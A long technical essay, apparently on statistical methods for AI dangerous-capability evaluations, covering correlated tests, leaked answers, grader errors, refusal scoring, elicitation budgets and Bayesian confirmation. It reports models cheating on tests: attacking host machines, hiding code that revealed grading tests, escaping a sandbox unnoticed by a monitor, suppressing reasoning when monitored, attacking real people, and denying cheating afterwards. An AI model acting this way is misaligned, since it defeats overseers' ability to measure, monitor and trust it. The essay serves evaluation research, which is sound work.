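| At least three are positive | 0.05% | 2.5% | 18.1% | 19.0% |
| All four are positive | Under 0.001% | 2.5% | 59.0% | 39.5% |

Correlation between the tests weakens each rule's main advantage. Acting on any positive almost eliminates misses when the tests are independent, but still misses one crossing in ten when they are correlated. Requiring all four to be positive makes false alarms extremely rare with independent tests, but only uncommon with correlated ones. The majority rule loses most of its protection against false alarms, with no offsetting benefit. At a correlation of 1, the four tests are effectively one test, so every rule gives 5% false alarms and 20% misses.

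The four tests that OpenAI used for the High threshold in biology are probably correlated, because they all concern troubleshooting and hands-on knowledge in the laboratory. Their scores also all depend on whether refusals count as successes. On a test of tacit knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33%, or 90% once OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests with this adjustment and on two without it, so the adjustment would have changed the verdict under a three-out-of-four rule. OpenAI called its decision precautionary and didn't present it as the result of counting how many tests crossed the threshold.

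The best rule depends on the threat model. If each test covers a separate route to serious harm, one genuine positive is enough, but if each covers a skill an attacker needs, all of them have to be positive. In the second case, the developer doesn't need the Bonferroni correction. A model that lacks one of the skills has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that skill, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Hait (2026) explains this in a more general setting in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*.

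That rule makes misses more likely. If a bottleneck assessment covers five skills, and each test has an independent 5% chance of missing a skill the model has, the assessment will wrongly clear a model with all five skills about 23% of the time.

A majority rule makes the most sense when the tests are noisy measures of the same skill. Even then, it treats a score one point above the threshold the same as a score 30 points above. Putting the scores on a common scale and averaging them would usually make better use of the evidence.

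### The cost in misses

Correcting for false alarms makes misses more likely, and a miss may be the worse error. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of detecting a crossing at the usual 5% significance level. If the developer runs four such tests and lowers the level for each to 1.25%, each test's chance of detecting a crossing falls to about 60%. This matters little if the dangerous ability would show up on all four tests and their results are independent, since the chance that all four miss it is under 3%. But if the ability would show up on only one test, the chance of missing it roughly doubles, from 20% to 40%. Making that test about 54% longer would restore its 80% chance of detection.

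It seems reasonable to leave screening tests uncorrected for repeated testing when an alarm leads only to a closer look. The developer should still calculate the combined false alarm rate and record every look, checkpoint and test. Otherwise, people who see an alarm may think there was only a 5% chance of a false one, when at least one was likely across all the tests.

Correcting for repeated looks can also reduce misses. If a developer treats doubt as a crossing, as Anthropic did under its 2025 policy, each extra look is another chance to clear a dangerous model by luck. A stricter standard for clearing the model at each look removes this added risk. For a developer that tests until it gets a reassuring result, this is the more important correction.

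Wald's test lets the developer set the two error rates separately. If the developer accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm but only a 1% chance of a miss, the upper limit in the example of 20% against 50% falls from 2.944 to 2.293, and the lower limit falls from −2.944 to −4.500. Three straight successes are then enough to raise the alarm, while clearing the model takes ten straight failures.

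## Faults that make a score too high or too low

The methods in the last two sections deal with chance, and most of them work better with more data. Some faults don't shrink with more data, so a larger test only makes the tester more confident in the wrong score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 52%, but it scores 60% because some of the answers have leaked. With 100 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 69%, which includes the true rate. With 1,000 questions from the same source, the interval narrows to 57% to 63% and no longer includes the true rate.

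### Answers seen in training

A model can answer from memory if its training data contained the test, a discussion of it, or the paper the questions came from. If the model has memorized the answers to 20 of 100 questions and gets half of the others right, it scores 60 instead of 50.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra on mathematics competition problems without allowing written working. It estimated that Astra could solve, half of the time, problems that take a strong student about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the institute warned that Astra's result may be inflated by problems it had already seen. Leaked problems could account for part of the eightfold jump, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it, since they would have to have helped Astra far more than Sol.

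The most direct check is to use material that the model cannot have seen, as OpenAI did when it replaced the old security flaws in ExploitBench with recent ones. Its test on SHP2, a well-studied human protein, uses unpublished laboratory measurements of 411 mutations. OpenAI gives the model the results for about half of the mutations as examples and asks it to predict the rest. Published work could still have revealed the effects of some mutations, so OpenAI keeps the well-studied ones out of the set to be predicted.

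A small set of fresh questions can reveal only a large leak. In the example above, the model would score about 60 on the old questions and 50 on 100 new ones, but the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 7 points. The new questions may also be harder.

Testers can sometimes check for memorisation by comparing results from tests they already have. OpenAI's ProtocolQA uses published laboratory protocols, while TroubleshootingBench uses protocols that are not available online. If Astra were relying on memory, it should do better against the experts on the published protocols. Instead, it fell short of the expert threshold on ProtocolQA and easily passed the one on TroubleshootingBench. The two tests differ in other ways and used different experts, so this is weak evidence against memorisation as the explanation for Astra's high score.

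### Shortcuts and leaked hints

A model can also find a shortcut through a task it has never seen. OpenAI discovered one in a protein-binding test that it has since retired. Each task presented five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target, but only one of them did. The instructions did not give the number of true binders. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some interim checkpoints had inferred the number from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true".

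The leaked hint could raise a model's score substantially. There are 31 ways to pick one or more proteins out of five, so a random guess at the exact set succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that knows there is one binder has only five options, so a random guess succeeds 20% of the time. That is two-thirds of the indicative threshold of 30%, with no knowledge of proteins. Astra scored 0%, so the hint did not cause a false alarm. But the zero is also hard to interpret, because a model that named one candidate at random every time would have done much better.

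Some shortcuts break the rules of the task. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat in some of its runs, unprompted. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the task (including the ones they were running on) and probed the testing software for the answer. More capable models did not cheat more often, so the institute thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models.

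UK AISI uses a language model to monitor the reasoning and actions in each run for cheating. This monitor misses some cases, so the institute treats its counts of cheating cases as lower bounds. Staff also review transcripts by hand before the institute publishes a capability result. Asking models about cheating afterwards works badly, because they did not consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half of the time.

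Catching the shortcut leaves the problem of how to score the run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In some runs it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

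| How METR counts cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes makes the score too high. Counting them as failures may make it too low, since the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

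In cybersecurity tests, a model that breaks into the testing system instead of the intended target has failed the task but carried out a real attack. If testers record only a zero, they lose what may be the most important result of the test.

### Faulty grading

A grader can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. The effect on the score is:

measured score = true score × (1 − r) + (1 − true score) × a

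Here r is the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and a is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If r is 10% and a is 5%, a model that gets nothing right scores 5%, and a perfect model scores 90%. A model needs a true score of about 88% to reach a measured 80%. These error rates raise scores when the true score is below 33% and lower them when it is above, so strong models look weaker than they are.

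OpenAI found a grading fault in *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find serious flaws in large, critical software. The model has to supply an input that triggers the flaw. OpenAI used a version with 183 known flaws in two JavaScript engines, the parts of a browser that run code from web pages. The public grader runs the model's input on the vulnerable software, on a copy with the intended flaw repaired, and on the latest release. It uses the results to decide whether the input triggers the intended flaw and whether the flaw comes from the expected source files.

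The grader could not trace flaws to source files accurately enough, which OpenAI says led to an "error ceiling". The phrase suggests that the grader rejected some correct answers, which would lower scores. OpenAI added a second AI agent that reads the record of the attempt and checks whether repairing the expected files stops the input from working. OpenAI also reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

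Switching to a better grader can make new scores hard to compare with old ones. OpenAI used the old grader for GPT-5.6 Sol's original system card, so a comparison between that card's score and Astra's would reflect a change of grader as well as a change of model. The older model has to be scored with the new grader too. An AI grader will also make some mistakes, so people should check a sample of its decisions. The sample should include failures as well as surprising successes, because checking those successes alone would miss the errors that make a score too low.

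Sometimes the task is broken. UK AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task so that no one could solve it, and any model that didn't cheat would have been marked as failing. The model under test tried so persistently to get around the problem that it set off a security alert. Running a known solution through each task before testing begins would catch most faults of this kind. Some mistakes are corrected only after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after releasing the model's system card, because it had misconfigured the original runs.

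A subtler fault arises when a test grades answers using a prediction. OpenAI used to test whether models could design DNA sequences that bind strongly to transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. A program called BPNet predicted how well each sequence would bind, and nobody made the sequences in a laboratory to check. OpenAI counted how often the model's design beat one from Ledidi, a free design tool. The indicative threshold was a win rate of 90%.

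BPNet makes errors, and a model that learns how BPNet scores sequences could produce ones that score highly but would bind poorly in reality. OpenAI expected such scores to become harder to distinguish from real progress in biology, and it retired the test. Astra won only 11% of the comparisons, so there was no false alarm. A second predictor helps catch the problem only if its errors differ from BPNet's. The surest check is to make some of the winning sequences and measure how well they bind. OpenAI's newer biology tests move in that direction by comparing a model's predictions with laboratory results.

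### Refusals and the 80% threshold

Of all these faults, refusals most clearly show how a counting rule alone can decide whether a model has crossed an indicative threshold. OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge, practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, has 60 multiple-choice questions. Astra scored 63.33%, or 90.00% after adjusting for refusals. These scores match 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals, with the refusals counted as correct in the adjusted score. OpenAI's count of refusals includes cautious answers that don't fully address the question.

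| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score | Above 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 38 out of 60 | 63.3% | No |
| Leave out | 38 out of 44 | 86.4% | Yes |
| Count as successes | 54 out of 60 | 90.0% | Yes |

Astra needed 48 right answers to reach 80%, so it would have had to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. If it had guessed at random among the four options, it would have got about 4 of them right and scored 70%. If it had done as well on them as on the questions it answered, it would have got about 14 right and scored 86%. A crossing therefore seems more likely than not. But models tend to refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest.

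OpenAI describes the refusal-adjusted score as a conservative upper bound, which makes it useful for ruling a capability out. Astra stayed below the threshold on ProtocolQA even with the adjustment, so refusals can't explain that result. A high adjusted score is much weaker evidence that a model has a capability, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Better refusal training can therefore look like growing knowledge of biology. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some reported scores mostly to these refusals.

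SecureBio leaves out refusals when it reports Astra's results on SecureBio's own tests. This gives a fair estimate if the refused questions are about as hard as the others. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, describes a different kind of test in which UK AISI also left out refusals. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it made an attempt, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

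However, Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused at the same rate in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there, compared with 45% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. The 16% is the better guide to what the model does when it is free to refuse, while the 45% better indicates what it could do for someone who had removed its refusals.

Testing a helpful-only model avoids having to choose a rule, and OpenAI does this on its Critical biology tests in areas where it has trained its models to refuse. But removing refusals requires different training, which may change the model's other abilities. The helpful-only version of Astra did slightly worse than the standard version on the SHP2 test but slightly better on two other Critical tests. These differences may be noise, but they are a reason to test both versions.

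### Weak tools and small budgets

Weak elicitation can lower a score more than people expect. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI research, cites a 2024 METR finding that better elicitation changed results on some tasks much more than a newer version of the model did. The audit argues that claims about a model's abilities describe only a test configuration if they leave out how the abilities were elicited.

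A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its work from step to step. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared scaffolds on GAIA, a test of everyday research tasks for AI assistants. Changing the scaffold moved one small model's score by more than 10 percentage points on the easiest level, and most models showed larger gaps on the next level up. The paper also cites a gap of about 30 points for a single model on a programming benchmark in 2025. The gap did not reliably shrink as models became more capable, and among Anthropic's models it grew with capability on the harder level.

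In a more recent case, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models perform in unfamiliar environments, and 99% when the testers connected it through different software. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous capability, but a 36-point change would move a model across most of the indicative thresholds described so far.

A model's computing budget also affects its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with far more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. The table shows the average gain over the score at a typical budget.

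| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
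| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains in the first two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. Even so, no standard correction would work for all five tests. HealthBench had by far the largest proportional increase in budget, but its scores hardly changed. The earlier worked example of an alert threshold allowed 5 points for better elicitation, which would be more than enough for HealthBench but less than half of what was needed for Humanity's Last Exam.

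Cybersecurity seems to be one of the areas where token budgets matter most. McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models on 71 tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving when they reached the cap, so their scores are lower bounds even with that budget.

A fixed computing budget can hide progress from one model to the next, because newer models often make better use of a larger one. Suppose an old model scores 40% at any budget, and a new one scores 42% with a small budget and 60% with a large one. A developer that screens both with the small budget will see a gain of only 2 points and may decide that the new model needs no further testing.

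Letting models submit revised answers also raised scores, by 6 to 17 points depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, and scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Counting any correct submission, like best-of-k scoring, is appropriate only for attackers who can quickly tell which attempt worked.

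Testers can check whether a low score comes from their set-up by running a positive control, a model already known to have the ability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that a failure can't be interpreted without one. Suppose a capable reference model succeeds in 30% of runs. An equally capable new model would fail ten independent runs in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten failures would be fairly reassuring. If the reference model succeeds in only 5% of runs, an equally capable new model would fail all ten about 60% of the time, so ten failures would be very weak evidence that the new model lacks the ability. The first model to reach a new level of ability has no such reference, so testers have to substitute an easier version of the task or a skilled person using the same tools.

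Testers also have to decide how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's rule that the effort should reflect the resources of the likely attackers. The review rates this rule fairly well but recommends that the developer state what resources it assumes those attackers have. Effort that is ample for imitating a lone novice could be far too little for imitating a criminal group.

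Deliberate underperformance, which testers may not be able to detect, also pushes scores down.

### Models that suspect a test

Recent models often consider in their reasoning whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, provides new evidence on this. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-release test.

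This figure shows only that the idea came up almost every time, not that the model reached a firm conclusion or acted differently as a result. It comes from research on how well monitors can catch misbehaviour, which did not compare capability scores. A set of 60 multiple-choice questions is obviously a test, and a model that recognises it as one may still answer as well as it can, as most students do in an exam. If suspicion does change performance, it could raise scores as well as lower them, since a model might work more carefully or look harder for weaknesses in the grader.

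The high rate of suspicion makes its effect difficult to measure. Out of 100 runs, only about four would be free of suspicion, too few for a comparison, and those four may differ from the others in other ways. Testers would learn more by giving the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing the scores.

Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing how awareness of a test affects a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses automated audits in which an investigator examines a model's internal workings and a judge scores the findings. The judge linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These audits concern conduct, such as whether a model follows rules, and cheema complains that Anthropic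 says little about which way the awareness pushed the model or how far. The 43% therefore can't be used to correct a biology or cybersecurity score.

A model can also be wrong when it suspects it is being tested. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that real people would suffer. A model's written reasoning about being tested is therefore an unreliable guide to why it acted, and testers shouldn't discard a result just because the word "evaluation" appears in the transcript.

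Awareness may distort capability scores more indirectly than directly, by making shortcuts harder to spot. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning than usual, and none during some of its successful attacks. A monitor that could also see its actions still caught every attack. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Testers who look for cheating should therefore rely mainly on the record of the model's actions.

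### When a test stops informing

A test is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI has retired two cybersecurity tests for this reason and is considering retiring two of its four tests for the High threshold in biology, including the tacit-knowledge test.

Suppose 99% of models past a capability threshold pass a certain test. When the test was new, only 20% of models below the threshold passed, so models past it were about five times as likely to pass. After a few years of general progress, 90% of models below the threshold pass too, and models past it are only 1.1 times as likely to pass. A failure would still be informative, since models below the threshold are ten times as likely to fail, but hardly any new model fails.

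Saturation can cause both kinds of error. A developer that still treats a pass as an alarm will get false alarms from nearly every model. One that uses the test to compare a new model with an old one may see both score 95% and conclude that they are equally capable, even if the new model is far stronger.

The highest score a model can achieve on a test may be below 100%. If 3 of the 60 answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and ambiguous questions lower this ceiling further. OpenAI believes that TroubleshootingBench may be nearing saturation, although Astra's refusal-adjusted score is only 63%. One sign of a ceiling is that scores stop rising from one model to the next while scores on other tests clearly improve. Another is that more reasoning doesn't raise the score, as on ExploitBench, where Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried.

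A saturated test can still help testers check their setup. If a strong model scores 60% on a test that its predecessors passed easily, testers should suspect the tools, the grader or a rise in refusals before concluding that the model is less capable.

### Checks to make before believing a score

- Run a known solution through every task, and have people check a sample of the answers that the grader accepted and a sample of those it rejected.
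- Search the record of each run for leaked hints and forbidden shortcuts, looking at actions as well as written reasoning.
- Compare the score with one on fresh or unpublished questions.
- Calculate the score with refusals as failures, left out and as successes. If the verdict changes, test a helpful-only model.
- Plot the score against the computing budget, and treat it as a lower bound if it is still rising at the end.
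- Put a model known to have the ability through the same set-up.
- Rerun the previous model after any change to the grader, tools or budget.
- Repeat some tasks with the obvious signs of a test removed.
- Confirm that clearly weaker models fail.

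## How much a second stage adds to the first

A score can pass every one of these checks and still be a false alarm, because any usable test flags some models that have not crossed the threshold. What an alarm is worth depends on the test's error rates and on how likely a crossing was before anyone ran the test. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

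The odds are the chance that the model has crossed the threshold divided by the chance that it has not, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The likelihood ratio works as it does in Wald's test, but here it compares models past the threshold with models short of it. The ratio is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative result.

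In an invented example, a developer puts the chance of a crossing at 10% and has a screening test with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. It raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.53, which is a chance of about 35%, so a positive result is still more likely to be false than true. A negative result is much stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.80, or 1/16, which cuts the chance from 10% to 0.7%.

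A ratio of 4.75 isn't unusually poor. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, estimates 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use. It also calculates that if 1% of people are actual positives, a test needs a ratio of 99 for half its alarms to be correct. If the developer had started with a 1% chance instead of 10%, a positive screen would have raised it to only about 5%.

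The starting figure is usually based on how close earlier models came to the threshold and how fast scores have been rising, which makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Sha and Zhao found in *BenchScope* (2026) that six scores on a public leaderboard carried about as much information as 1.7 independent measures. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single factor accounted for 79% of the variation in models' scores across twelve benchmarks. If the 10% starting figure already reflects a model's high general scores, and the screen mostly tracks those scores too, multiplying by the full 4.75 exaggerates how much the screen adds.

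### Adding a confirming study

Suppose the developer follows a positive screen with a confirming study that has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 17, which raises the odds that the model has the capability from 0.53 to about 9, or a 90% chance. If the study is negative, the chance falls to about 8%.

The table shows the same calculation as counts, for 4,000 imaginary models of which 10% have crossed the threshold.

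| Result | Models that have crossed | Models that have not | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative screen, no study | 20 | 2,880 | 0.7% |
| Positive screen, negative study | 57 | 684 | 7.7% |
| Positive screen, positive study | 323 | 36 | 90% |
| Total | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |

If the developer declares a crossing only when both results are positive, false alarms drop from 720 to 36, or from 20% of the models that have not crossed to 1%. But misses rise from 20 to 77, or from 5% of true crossings to 19%. Of those 77 models, 57 tested positive on the screen and then falsely negative in the study. To keep total misses to 10%, the developer would need a study with a sensitivity of about 95%. Designing a confirming study purely to weed out false alarms may therefore be a mistake.

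In this example, a positive screen and a negative study almost cancel out. Their likelihood ratios multiply to 0.75, so the probability that the model has crossed the threshold stays close to the original 10%. A model with these results is about eleven times as likely to have crossed the threshold as one that the screen cleared, so recording both simply as "below threshold" would be misleading.

The starting estimate of the chance that a model has crossed the threshold still matters after two stages. With the same two positive results, a developer who started at 1% would reach only 45%, while one who started at 30% would reach 97%. Two people who agree about both tests can therefore still disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

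### How many positives are enough

If every positive multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratio, the number of positives needed is:

n = log(odds wanted / odds at the start) / log(likelihood ratio of one positive)

Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives this formula for medical screening and rounds the answer up to a whole number. Raising the probability from 10% to 95% means multiplying the odds by 171, from 1/9 to 19. With tests as good as the screen, the formula gives 3.3, so the developer needs four positive results. With tests as good as the confirming study, it gives 1.8, so two are enough.

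| Starting chance | Chance wanted | Positives needed, ratio 4.75 | Positives needed, ratio 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 1% | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| 10% | 99% | 5 | 3 |
| 30% | 95% | 3 | 2 |

The number of confirmations to require depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed crossing would do. The formula also assumes that every result is positive. One negative from the screen divides the odds of a true crossing by 16, which nearly cancels two positives. Requiring four positives out of four would miss about 19% of true crossings, the same share as the two-stage procedure.

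Medicine has used a rule of this kind for HIV. *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* explains that countries where at least 5% of adults had HIV could diagnose it after two consecutive positive tests, while other countries needed three. The aim was for 99% of diagnoses to be correct. The formula gives almost the same cutoff. A test that just meets the World Health Organization's minimum standards, 99% sensitivity and 98% specificity, has a likelihood ratio of 49.5, so two positives reach 99% certainty if the starting chance is above about 4%.

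### Tests that fail together

All of this assumes that the tests make unrelated errors. Suppose instead that the screen and the study share a flaw, and that the study also wrongly flags half of the models the screen wrongly flagged. Then 360 models that have not crossed the threshold test positive on both, instead of 36, and the 323 true crossings are only 47% of the double positives. The study's likelihood ratio falls from 17 to 1.7, so a long and expensive study adds very little.

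A developer could easily fail to notice this. The 360 models are 10% of all those that have not crossed, so the study's real specificity is at most 90%. The 95% figure must have come from models without the flaw, such as older ones that do badly on both tests. If the study really had 95% specificity across all models, the overlap would be limited. The formula for two related tests, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* applies to a disease of sheep, adds one term to the usual multiplication:

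share of non-crossings positive on both = (1 − specificity of test 1) × (1 − specificity of test 2) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tests' errors coincide, and it is zero when the errors are unrelated. In the example, multiplying the two false-positive rates gives 1%. The covariance can add at most 4 percentage points, because the two tests together can't flag more models than the study does alone. Even at that maximum, a model flagged by both tests would have at least a 64% chance of having the capability.

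Adding more tests doesn't help much against a flaw that affects all of them. Suppose 2% of models, whether or not they have crossed the threshold, have a fault such as leaked answers that makes every test positive. If no models had this fault, four positives from tests like the screen would give a 98% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. When 2% have it, four or five positives give only 81%, and ten give 77%. The chance falls because tests sometimes miss a real crossing, so a longer run of positives with no misses is more likely to come from the fault.

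*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found this pattern in police line-ups. The paper started from even odds of guilt and assumed that 1% of line-ups were biased enough to make 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, whether or not the suspect was guilty. The chance of guilt never reached 95%, however many witnesses agreed.

So a different kind of test is usually more informative than another of the same kind, even if it is less accurate. Suppose the developer follows the positive screen with a test that has 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and whose errors are unrelated to the screen's. A second positive would raise the probability that the model has the capability to 65%, compared with 47% for the more accurate study that shares the screen's flaw.

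HIV testing has the same problem. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* (Kosack, Shanks and colleagues, 2017) compared eight rapid tests on samples from six African clinics. One test, Determine, wrongly flagged 124 HIV-negative samples, and another, Vikia, wrongly flagged 46 of those. If their errors had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 5. The researchers included extra samples with unclear results, so these errors would be rarer in ordinary use. One possible cause of the overlap is that manufacturers sometimes relabel each other's products, so two brands can contain the same active ingredient. Two AI benchmarks that draw on the same bank of questions would have a similar weakness.

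The World Health Organization now recommends that every country require three consecutive positive tests for an HIV diagnosis, and advises countries to check first which tests give false positives on the same samples. Accrombessi, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity of false reactivity profiles of HIV assays*, report that 14 countries did this by running candidate tests on samples known to be negative. Nine found at least one pair of tests that gave false positives on the same sample. Three pairs did so in Mali but not in Zambia, so one country's results did not reliably predict another's.

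### What counts as a different kind of test

For AI, the best measurements of shared errors concern graders rather than whole tests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better, on examples where the right choice was known. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right about 92% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Together, the three carried about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

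Using models from different companies hardly helped. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models. Mixing strong and weak models worked better, as adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But each model's accuracy still mattered. A majority vote of the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models alone was right 93% of the time, against 92% for the mixed group of eleven.

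A second stage that uses a different technology can still repeat the first stage's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that their mistakes were correlated too. The paper couldn't separate the possible causes, but one is that every judge applied the grading instructions too literally. If so, switching to another type of judge wouldn't fix the problem, because the fault would be in the instructions.

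The choice of a confirming study should therefore depend on what could have made the first result wrong. If the screen was a multiple-choice test that counted refusals as successes, another test scored in the same way could repeat the error. A laboratory trial would not, because people carry out the work and the result is physical. If the screen used published security flaws, a confirming study should use flaws that nobody had found before, because a second set of published flaws could also have leaked into training. Balayla adds that repeating a medical test under the same conditions, soon afterwards or with the same person reading the result, may not give an independent observation. This is a reason for AI developers to have new people run the confirming study with their own tools, and to withhold the screening result from whoever grades it.

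### Working without measured error rates

The calculations so far use invented sensitivities and specificities because very few models are known to have crossed a threshold, and no one seems to have published measured rates for a test of a dangerous capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* notes that AI laboratories routinely build reference models with a known ability but almost never report how often their tests detect it.

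People have measured error rates for simpler judgements. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked an automated grader against human labels on 600 jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The grader counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. It missed 33% of successes in biology but 11% in cybersecurity, so an error rate measured in one domain may not hold in another.

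Without measurements, a developer can still work with ranges. The next table shows the two-stage calculation for two more cases: weaker tests with a lower starting chance, and stronger tests with a higher starting chance.

| | Low end | Original example | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Screen: sensitivity, specificity | 80%, 60% | 95%, 80% | 95%, 90% |
| Study: sensitivity, specificity | 70%, 85% | 85%, 95% | 90%, 98% |
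| Chance after a positive screen | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| Chance after two positives | 33% | 90% | 99% |

A positive screen alone does not come close to establishing a crossing anywhere in these ranges. After two positives, the chance of a crossing is at least one in three, which is high for a danger of this size, but whether a crossing is nearly certain depends on numbers that nobody has. The table assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, so a shared flaw could bring the chance below one in three.

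A limit on an error rate can be useful even if the exact rate is unknown. If the developer can defend the claims that its study catches at least 70% of crossings and wrongly flags at most 15% of other models, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of at least about 4.7. That result raises the probability that the model has crossed the threshold from 35% after a positive screen to at least 71%.

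The calculation can also start from the desired probability. Raising the probability of a crossing from 35% to 95% takes a likelihood ratio of 36. If the study has 85% sensitivity, it must wrongly flag no more than about one in 42 of the models that have not crossed the threshold. Experts who can't agree on the probability of a crossing may find it easier to discuss whether a weaker model could pass the study that often.

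### Calibrating with weaker or specially trained models

Older and weaker models can be the known negatives. If 19 unrelated models that clearly haven't crossed the threshold all test negative, the false alarm rate is below 15% with 95% confidence, by the same formula that applies to a run of failures. Showing that the rate is below one in 42 would take about 125 such models, all testing negative. That is practical for a cheap screen, if enough models exist, but not for a laboratory trial. Models from one company resemble each other, so 19 of them provide less evidence than 19 unrelated ones.

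The bigger problem is that a specificity measured on models from several years ago will probably be too high. Those models are weak and so easy to clear, whereas a false alarm is most likely for a model just below the threshold.

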